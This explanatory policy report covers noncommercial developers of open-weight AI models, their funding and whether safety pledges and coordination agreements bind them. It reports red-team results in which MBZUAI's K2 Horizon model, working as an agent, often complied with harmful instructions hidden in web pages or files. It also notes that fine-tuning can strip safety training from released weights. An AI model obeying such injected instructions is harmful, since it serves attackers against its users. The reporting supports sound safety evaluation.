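# Nonprofit, academic and state-funded developers of open AI models, and whether coordination agreements can reach them

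## Who builds open models outside the AI companies

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Most of the famous ones come from companies that sell access to them. A smaller number come from nonprofits, universities, volunteer collectives and state-funded institutes, which train models and give them away. These noncommercial developers do not depend on selling what they train. Over the past few years, governments and AI companies have worked out safety promises for makers of advanced models, nearly always with companies in mind. Whether such promises could reach noncommercial developers depends a good deal on who funds them and who could tell them to stop.

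### What a release contains

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it has learned, usually billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its developer.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. It is a convenient example of where weights come from because Ai2 published almost everything about it. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model was trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Two short stages followed. One used 100-billion-token batches heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other used 100 billion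 tokens rich in long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The Olmo team trained it first on worked examples to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. Developers can make several models from one base model, such as Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which replies directly.

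The main run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This figure excludes salaries, the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe (the data mixture, training stages, settings and code), and the 21 extra days of reinforcement learning behind an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. Even so, a well-endowed charity can afford that sum.

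An open-weight model may come with little besides its weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and method, so outsiders can inspect the training and repeat it. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published the code, the training logs, copies of the model saved during training, the tokens used in training, and the larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which it drew the pre-training mix. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement calls this the "model flow", defined as every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create and modify a model.

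Fully open models are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that releasing weights without data is "open distribution" and doesn't make a model open.

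Companies generally release only weights, while noncommercial developers release everything, but there are exceptions. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts SmolLM as fully open, although its maker, Hugging Face, is a company. He puts Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. For any agreement about releases, what a developer releases matters more than whether it is a company. A promise to hold back dangerous weights covers everything an open-weight developer releases, but only part of what Ai2 releases.

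### Measuring the size of a training run

Comparisons between developers usually rest on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). There is a rule of thumb for it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. For the pre-training of Olmo 3 32B:

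6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The rule slightly underestimates training compute because it leaves out some operations, notably part of the computation that relates tokens to one another. It is still accurate enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, which is the kind of distinction AI laws make.

The word "active" is there because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. A name such as Marin 535B-A23B means 535 billion parameters in total, of which 23 billion are active. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute. Marin 535B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which works out at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Apertus, a Swiss model, has only 70 billion parameters but uses all of them on every token. Its training on 15 trillion tokens works out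 at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times as much as Marin's.

### Who pays, and who could say no

According to Ai2, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in 2014. His money funded it for years, and it has since also received grants from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Nobody owns Ai2. Its board and large donors can decide against a future model, and apart from the law, there is little other formal power over it. The releases Ai2 listed between August and November 2026 include software for training large mixture-of-experts models and a small model that writes scientific reports, but no successor to Olmo 3.

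EleutherAI started in 2020 as volunteers on a chat server and later became a nonprofit funded by donations and grants. Its best-known work is Pythia, a 2023 family of research models in many sizes. Newer nonprofits include Trillium Labs, run by Nathan Lambert, who led post-training for Olmo at Ai2. According to his newsletter, Interconnects, Trillium works on "the open science of frontier AI" (frontier meaning the most capable current models).

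Marin began as a Stanford project, and people still call it one. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) presented it as an "open lab" at the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Marin joined the nonprofit Open Athena around August 2025 and has since grown from one full-time employee to ten, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing power for Marin's biggest training run, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026). A university, a nonprofit's board and an outside donor have therefore each had some influence over Marin at some point.

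Marin began training its 535B model in August 2026, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives 5 November as the day pre-training ended. Marin publishes its architecture, data and predicted results while a run is still going. Someone who wanted to stop the model's release in November could still have objected to releasing the final weights, but much of the recipe was already public. The project's latest finished model is Snowball, which *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced on 29 October. It is smaller, with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and everything needed to reproduce it is on public sites.

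Apertus is closer to a pure university model. Its developers (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025) come mostly from EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, and from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on up to 4,096 chips. Swiss taxpayers fund both the universities and the supercomputer. A direct order to researchers not to publish would be unusual in a university, but a supercomputing centre routinely decides who gets computing time, and a project of this size cannot go ahead without that time.

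At least on paper, governments can stop state institutes from releasing open models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. The Chinese authorities back Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the Intern models. The Institute of Foundation Models is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. The institute released *K2-V2* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model, with its complete training data, and followed it in September 2026 with K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) said that the launch "cements the UAE's leadership" in building such systems. A government that promotes open releases as a sign of national leadership has, for now, a reason not to stop them.

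| Developer | Legal form | Main funder | Flagship model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | US nonprofit | Paul Allen's philanthropy; later also public and corporate grants | Olmo 3.1 32B (December 2025) | Weights, data, code, logs, intermediate checkpoints |
| EleutherAI | US nonprofit, formerly a volunteer group | Donations and grants | Pythia (2023) | Weights, data, code |
| Marin | Project of a nonprofit, Open Athena; began at Stanford | Open Athena; donated computing power | Snowball 67B-A2B (October 2026) | Weights, data, code, public record of the run |
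| Apertus | Consortium of Swiss public universities and a supercomputing centre | Swiss state | Apertus 70B (September 2025) | Weights, code, checkpoints, scripts that rebuild the training data |
| Institute of Foundation Models | Part of a state-funded university, MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi government | K2 Horizon 375B-A23B (September 2026) | Weights, data, code, method |
| TII | Government research institute | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon series | Weights, some data |
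| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Chinese authorities | Intern series | Weights, some tools |
| Nous Research (borderline) | Venture-backed company | Venture capital | Hermes series | Weights; code of the Hermes agent |

### Nous Research and decentralised training

Nous Research is a commercial developer, legally a company and funded by investors, although it can look like a collective from the outside. It formed in 2023 to oppose what it saw as the centralisation of AI, and became known for adapting Meta's open Llama models. Fortune (2025) reported a $50 million investment, almost all of it from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm, after earlier rounds of about $20 million. Nous raised another $90 million in October 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to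 businesses*, adds that the Wall Street Journal put the company's value at $1.5 billion, and that the money will go into a business version of Hermes, its AI agent. Nous is therefore looking for paying customers.

It belongs in the table anyway because of Psyche, its network for training models on computers that belong to many different people. Psyche coordinates the participants through a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). An ordinary training run takes place in one data centre, and whoever controls the data centre can switch it off. If strangers could train a strong model over a network like Psyche, there might be no board, donor or data centre owner to talk to.

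Leaderless development of open models is still mostly a prospect. In *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, Nous Research invited people who wanted to train a model on the network to contact the company first, which makes it a gatekeeper of sorts. BLOOM, the best-known community model, was also less leaderless than it sounds. Hundreds of volunteer researchers built it in 2022, but they trained it on a French public supercomputer, and the French state could have refused them the computing time.

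### What holds up a corporate pledge

A corporate pledge is a company's public promise about how it will build, test or release its models. The leading example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, also called the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which state what capabilities would be too dangerous and what the developer will do if a model reaches them. They also promised to hold back models whose risks they could not limit. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them.

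Some of the pressure on AI companies to keep their promises comes from customers. A hospital or a bank can ask to see safety documents before it signs a contract, and can take its business away later. Investors stand to lose money in a scandal and often have a say in who runs the company. People harmed by a product can sue a firm that has the money to pay damages, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. A company that keeps its promises also has a better case against stricter rules. Regulators can act directly too. Stanford HAI describes how an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. That order could work because Anthropic had not released the models' weights, whereas an order to Ai2 would not remove Olmo 3 from the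 computers of people who have already downloaded it.

How much each of these pressures contributes is more a matter of judgement than measurement, but most are weak or absent for a noncommercial developer, sometimes deliberately. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, set up his safety laboratory LawZero as a nonprofit to shield its research from market and government pressure, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. He was concerned that commercial laboratories might drift from their missions. That concern is fair, but nonprofit status also shields a laboratory from the pressures that discourage companies from breaking their commitments.

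Customers have little leverage over these developers. GeekWire noted that Ai2 now pitches Olmo for commercial use as well as research, but a company that downloads the model for free has no business to withdraw. K2 Horizon is a partial exception, because cloud companies such as AWS offer access to it and have their own customers to consider. Even if they all dropped it, people could still download the weights.

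Nonprofit laboratories rely on donors instead of investors, and donors want something different. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* describes these laboratories as caught between increasingly wary funders and tempting offers to turn for-profit, so donors have leverage. It is less clear whether they would use it against a release, because the money is meant to support openness. When David Siegel, Open Athena's founder and chairman, thanked the Huang Foundation for its gift, he said that the frontier of AI "shouldn't be built inside a black box".

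These developers also face less liability. Injured people can sue a charity or a university, but the free licences on these models usually disclaim responsibility for what users do, and state bodies can often claim immunity. The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive promises is mostly limited to organisations that operate for profit.

Regulation can sometimes influence these developers. The Apertus team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 even to copies of the web that others had collected earlier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they made these choices so that the models would comply with the data provisions of the European Union's AI Act. Those rules were written mainly for companies, but they changed what a group of universities did, even though Switzerland is not in the EU and the team had no EU sales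 to protect. It is harder to tell whether regulation would have a similar effect in Abu Dhabi and Shanghai, where the government that would enforce a rule also pays for the models.

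## Which safety pledges these developers have signed

TII, the Abu Dhabi government institute behind the Falcon models, is the only noncommercial developer that has signed the Seoul commitments. It does not seem to have published the safety framework it promised. Ai2, EleutherAI, Open Athena, the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, MBZUAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have not signed, though Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a safety framework.

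### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit they co-hosted in Seoul. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertakes to assess the risks of its models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches them. If it can't keep the risks below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The safety frameworks were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

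The commitments allow open release. Their security clauses cover only "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so they don't require a developer to guard weights it has given away. But the promise to hold back dangerous models should restrict open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer can keep a risk below its threshold by monitoring users, filtering requests and banning accounts, none of which works on a downloaded model. A small number of harmful training examples can also undo a downloaded model's safety training, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend that developers count an open-weight model as over a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

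Every mention of a model in the pledge refers to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer that trails the leaders, as most noncommercial developers do, can therefore sign and keep releasing models without breaking the pledge. The required capability also rises as better models appear, so a model that would have counted in 2024 can later fall outside the definition even though it is no less dangerous.

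State institutes raise another difficulty, because the commitments treat a signatory's home government as a trusted outsider that helps set thresholds and receives information too sensitive to publish. The British government is plainly an outsider to Google DeepMind, but TII's home government is close to being its owner. The drafters probably did not have such cases in mind. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes all sixteen first signatories, including TII, as "AI technology companies".

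Four more signatories joined on 7 February 2025, the date given in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, all companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has tracked which signatories then published a framework. The table sorts the twenty signatories by what METR found.

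| Document named by METR in 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety policy | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Similar document | IBM, Samsung |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu |

### TII's missing framework

On the day of the announcement, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it was committed to making its models open-source, Stickings reports in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*. Those two positions are compatible as long as TII can describe a model that it would keep closed, which it would do in a safety framework.

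METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in March 2025, a month after the deadline, covers twelve frameworks, none of them from TII. TII was still absent when METR updated the list that December. METR does not present the list as complete, so it could have missed a framework, but these documents are meant for the public, and one that METR could not find in ten months would be of little use. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, a friendly profile of AI governance in Abu Dhabi, does not mention a framework either. It quotes TII's Ray O Johnson describing the emirate's research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design" and refers generally to TII's work on safety and evaluation, but it cites no published thresholds. Most likely TII has not written any or has not made them public.

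The commitments set a deadline for publishing a framework and exempt no signatory from it. TII could argue that they apply only to models that match the world's best, which Falcon does not, but IBM, Naver, Samsung and G42 were not making the world's most capable models either, and they all published something. Five companies are in the same row of the table as TII, so one institute's lapse among the six is no evidence that noncommercial developers keep their promises less often.

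It is also unclear whether TII's promise would still apply if another organisation took over releasing its models. According to Computer Weekly, TII's parent body has set up the Falcon Foundation, a nonprofit meant to lead the open release of generative models, starting with Falcon. The commitments bind the organisations that signed and contain no clause about affiliates or successors. If the foundation takes over release decisions, Abu Dhabi could argue that TII's signature does not cover them.

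### How G42 compares

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, signed the Seoul pledge on the same day as TII. It published its safety framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and presented it as part of its commitment to the pledge, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025).

The framework initially covers two dangers, automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. According to G42's summary, a model's test results determine which of four levels of safeguards against misuse and which of four levels of security against theft it needs. The summary mentions open-source release only at the lowest security level, where a model poses no significant security risk. At the next level, G42 would control access to the model. TII has not supplied a rule of this sort, linking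 a model's test results to the decision whether to release its weights.

G42's document also looks thorough compared with those of much bigger developers. In a March 2025 comparison, METR checked developers' policies for nine elements, including thresholds, security measures, conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy. Only G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all nine. The result is slightly weaker evidence for G42 because it says it developed its framework with METR and another safety organisation, SaferAI.

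A larger limitation is that METR checked what the documents contain, not whether developers follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a more demanding scheme, but it also relies on the text. For example, a developer earns credit for explaining how much time, access and expertise it gives its red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses). A developer could score well with a framework it never consults, while a careful developer with no framework would score nothing. The public record is therefore good evidence of who promised, who published and what they wrote. Evidence that a pledge changed a developer's conduct would have to come from release decisions, such as a delayed model, a launch stopped by a test, or a threshold applied when it was inconvenient. G42 has promised annual transparency reports and a governance board that investigates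 breaches, which could eventually supply such evidence.

Commercial pressure could explain the difference between the two Abu Dhabi signatories, G42 and TII, but so could many other factors, and one pair of organisations is too few to tell which explanation is right. Stickings notes that Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 a month before the Seoul summit. A company with such a partner has good reason to look responsible, and TII had no comparable investor to reassure.

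### The largest open model in Abu Dhabi comes from a non-signatory

MBZUAI never signed the Seoul commitments, though TII, another of the emirate's state-funded developers, did. MBZUAI dates its Institute of Foundation Models to May 2025, a year after the summit and three months after the last signatories joined. MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the 34 billion in the largest model of TII's 2025 Falcon-H1 family.

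This happened because organisations sign the commitments, not the governments that own them. The same government funds both institutes and could presumably ask both to follow the same rules, but TII's signature does not oblige the government to do so. A new laboratory founded by a government does not automatically become a signatory either.

A single model can involve developers from both sides of the list. In January 2026, G42, the chip company Cerebras and MBZUAI's institute jointly announced K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, according to Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*. G42 had a safety framework, but MBZUAI had signed no safety pledges. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), the developers' account of the release, describes safety tests but does not mention G42's thresholds or levels.

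Those tests show how testing a model differs from having a safety framework. The team ran them as the last step before release. K2 Think V2 gave safe responses about 98% of the time on violent, hateful, criminal and medical content, which the team rated as low risk. On privacy, personal data and physical safety, the figure was 83%, which the team rated as "Critical" risk. It released the model anyway, noting that there was room for improvement. That may have been reasonable, since the rating concerned things like leaking personal details, not weapons. But a safety framework would require some response to a "Critical" rating, and the team attached no consequence to it.

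*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on MBZUAI's newer models, describes much more extensive testing than before. The team put 88 sets of safety questions to each model in chat. It also ran 311 tasks, 254 of them malicious, in which the models worked as agents, using a browser, files and code in a sealed environment. The 375B model gave no usable help in 58.3% of the malicious tasks. It did far worse when the harmful instructions were hidden in material it came across while working, such as a web page or a file. In 40 such cases, it fully refused once and gave the attacker at least partly usable help 25 times.

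The team concluded from this that the results do not support letting any of the six models work unattended as an agent, and that a person should approve consequential actions. This is more candid than many companies are, but users got the advice late. The models had been available to download since 3 September, under a licence that permits almost any use, and the technical report followed in November. In early September the page for a compressed version of the flagship, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, had benchmark scores and instructions for running the model but no safety section.

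More seriously, the team left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks out of both sets of tests. METR lists help with biological weapons among the dangers that safety frameworks cover most often. Without that test, MBZUAI has no published basis for judging whether its model crosses a biological threshold, though the model may well be far below one. Even if MBZUAI had signed in Seoul, it could have argued that the pledge doesn't cover K2 Horizon because the model trails the best closed models.

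Signatures may reveal little about how safely a model behaves. In the same agent tests, models' behavior had no obvious connection with their developers' records on safety pledges. On the malicious tasks, K2 Horizon scored 58.3%, about level with the 58.7% of a model from DeepSeek, another non-signatory. The safest of the four models compared was GLM-5.2, at 71.6%. Its developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed in Seoul but appears in the bottom row of the table. Each model attempted each task only once, and nobody first tried to remove its safety training, as an attacker with the weights could.

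### Pledges made for companies

Other well-known voluntary arrangements are closer to company-only. In July 2023 the White House announced safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies joined in September. Neither group included a nonprofit, a university or a state institute.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in the same month as the first White House announcement. They opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. A nonprofit could in principle qualify, but the founders defined frontier models as those that go beyond the most advanced existing ones, and no noncommercial developer has released such a model. The Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends clear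 thresholds, reasons for choosing them and a planned method for testing whether a model has crossed them. It addresses "firms", but a university could follow the same advice without joining the Forum.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signing it is a way to show that a developer is meeting a legal duty. The European Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, and IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains that the code is meant to help industry comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's appeal to nonprofits and universities therefore depends on whether that legal duty applies to them. The Apertus team chose to follow the Act's data provisions, which suggests that some academic developers will take such rules seriously. Those choices concerned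 whose data the team could use, though, while a safety framework addresses which capabilities would be too dangerous to release.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The most developed safety policy from a noncommercial developer comes from outside the Seoul process. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a model for other developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework's two kinds of threshold. Yellow lines are early warnings, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before going further. Red lines mark unacceptable risks, and crossing one can lead to limits on development or public release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents,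 and the framework lists specific tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill to assess this risk.

The laboratory also applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed a range of leading models across seven areas of risk. None crossed a red line. Most crossed a yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026, in a paper with the same title. The laboratory has thus shown more than TII has, without signing a pledge. But this work assesses the field at large, and a harder test will be whether the laboratory holds back one of its own Intern models because of a red line.

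A second version of the framework recommends that developers handle models in the middle, or yellow, zone by verifying users, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. Tse and colleagues point out that all of these measures depend on the developer controlling access. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the weights of its Intern models, so the main yellow-zone measures would not work on its own releases.

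Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote their November 2026 framework to fill this gap. It keeps the coloured zones but changes what each one means for weights. In the green zone, a developer can release the weights openly if the risk stays acceptable even after someone deliberately removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, it should release in stages, limit access to vetted researchers and approved users, or offer the model through its own servers while it decides about the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot recall it, and other people have to limit the damage. These rules apply only to models near the frontier in the relevant areas of risk, and the framework recommends lighter measures for the rest. On that reading, most noncommercial models would get the lighter treatment for now.

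Tse and colleagues also give an example of a developer acting this way, which is rarer than a published policy. Z.AI was worried about harmful uses of its GLM-5.3 model, so it first let selected security partners test it under controlled conditions. It then gave wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a document that Z.AI co-wrote, and it does not establish that the Seoul pledge influenced the decision.

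Noncommercial developers may find it hard to follow this example. Z.AI can sell access to a model before releasing its weights, but a nonprofit with no paid service earns nothing during the delay. Staged release also depends on the developer finishing its model in private, and Marin, for one, trains in public.

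## Why a few independent releasers could undo an agreement, in theory

Suppose the leading AI companies agreed to hold back the weights of any model with some dangerous ability. Ai2, Marin, MBZUAI and most other noncommercial developers would still be free to publish such a model as soon as they could build one. A single release would be enough to undo the agreement, because anyone can copy published weights. This could happen even if no developer was greedy or careless. When well-meaning developers each judge a risk for themselves, a harmful release becomes more likely than any of them would expect.

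### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants to take the step only if it does more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, so each member estimates it with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members will see that and hold back. But the most optimistic member decides the outcome, and the larger the group, the more the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winner is often the bidder who overvalued the item most.

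If n developers each have a probability p of misjudging a harmful release as safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n. So:

P(at least one releases) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each independently have a probability p = 0.1 of wrongly releasing a harmful model, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. An agreement that binds seven of them leaves three free to decide, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27. Partial coverage helps a good deal, but even a single outsider leaves a risk of 0.1.

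The formula fits open models because each developer decides on releases solely by its own judgement, with no shared standards, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. It also fits noncommercial developers in particular, because Bostrom and colleagues leave self-interest out of their model, so the problem would remain even if nobody stood to gain from a release.

### When developers judge alike

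The figure of 0.65 depends on the ten developers making independent errors. Real developers read the same papers and run many of the same safety tests. In a note to an earlier version, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, accept that real agents are likely to have overlapping information, but they give no figures for it. Some simple cases show how much it matters:

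| How the ten developers judge | Probability of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| Each independently | 0.65 |
| Half the time all alike, half the time independently | 0.38 |
| In three blocs, each judging as one | 0.27 |
| Always all alike | 0.10 |

Shared judgement lowers the risk of a lone mistake, but when it fails, everyone is wrong at once and nobody is left to object.

Developers may also agree because they share an enthusiasm for open release rather than evidence, since people who think it is a bad idea seldom start laboratories to do it. If that selection raised p to 0.3, the probability of a harmful release would be 0.3 even if all ten always judged alike, and 0.97 if they judged independently. Bostrom and colleagues treat shared optimism as a separate problem because the curse affects even unbiased judges, but open developers could easily have both problems.

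### Remedies for the curse

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, up to the point where the group no longer acts too often. The most obvious way to achieve this is to share evidence and discuss it before acting. That doesn't always work, because people can still disagree afterwards, and some evidence is dangerous to share, such as details of how a model helps someone make a pathogen.

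Developers could also correct their own estimates of a release's value. A developer's decision matters only if nobody else releases, so the developer should consider what the others' restraint implies about the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation.

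*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this further with an example of 15 researchers who each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each researcher's first impression is right 75% of the time. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. Fully rational researchers with a favourable impression would publish only about 15% of the time. This would reduce the chance of a harmful paper appearing to 43%, but a good paper would go unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

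Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide, whether by following existing laws and customs, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). The pause held until attendees of a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

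Developers of open models have no such body to defer to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that government bodies recognise restricting releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for doing it. National laws might only shift the problem from developers to governments, because the most optimistic government would then decide for everyone. The outcome of a vote could depend on who votes, because open developers might well approve a release that most of the people exposed to the risk would reject.

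### How much delay an agreement can buy

Say the signatories could release a capability today but hold it back for R months. The best outside developer willing to release it trails them by L months. The public then gets the capability after R months or L months, whichever is shorter:

delay gained ≤ min(R, L)

An outsider undermines an agreement only if it trails the signatories by less time than the pledge lasts. If the signatories pledge to hold back a model for 18 months and the outsider trails by 8, the agreement delays release by at most 8 months, and extending the pledge to 36 months adds nothing. If the outsider trails by 24 months, the signatories get the full 18-month delay.

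The actual delay may be shorter, because someone could steal the weights. L should be the lag while the signatories are holding back, which may be longer than the lag today. Many open developers build on companies' open weights, as Nous Research did with Llama, so they might fall further behind if companies stopped publishing them.

Suppose ten outsiders all reach the capability after 8 months, and each independently has a 0.1 chance of misjudging it as safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.65. If none does, the agreement delays release by 18 months, so the average delay is 0.65 × 8 + 0.35 × 18 ≈ 11.5 months. Bringing seven of the outsiders into the agreement raises the average to about 15.3 months, even though three remain outside.

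*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a similar minimum. In its model, an actor denied a capability gets it through whichever route opens first, such as theft, independent development or someone else's release. If two independent routes would each take two years on average, the first opens after only one year on average. Adding outside developers can likewise shorten L even if none of them is faster than the rest.

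Delay is useful only if people use the time. Commey calculates how often a defender with early access would put protections in place before an adversary gets a comparable model. With a one-year head start, defenders succeed about 70% of the time if they take about five months on average and adversaries take just over a year. If defenders take two years and adversaries take three months, the same head start is enough only 11% of the time.

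### How a nonprofit's payoffs differ from a company's

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, examined when AI companies would cooperate on safety instead of racing. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work, and defects if it doesn't. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks others are to cooperate, and on its payoff under each of the four combinations of its choice and theirs. Their analysis covers companies and leaves government-led development as an open question, but the same method works for noncommercial developers. The example below uses invented numbers, and "cooperating" in it means withholding model weights.

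| | Others hold back | Others release |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Company releases | 3 | 2 |
| Noncommercial developer holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Noncommercial developer releases | 5 | 4 |

The company does best by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that others will too. Anything that builds trust, such as inspections or published safety plans, can therefore persuade it to hold back. The noncommercial developer has the same payoffs, plus two points whenever it releases, because it values openness. It does better by releasing no matter what the others do, so trust alone won't change its decision. Someone would have to change its payoffs, for example by offering a grant worth more than three points on the condition that it holds back.

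The real incentives differ in strength and sometimes in direction:

| Incentive | Effect on a company | Effect on a noncommercial developer |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Mixed: rewards speed, but also keeping weights private to sell access | Little |
| Liability | Towards restraint | Weakly towards restraint |
| Reputation among scientists | Usually minor | Towards release |
| Mission | Usually towards restraint | Often towards release |

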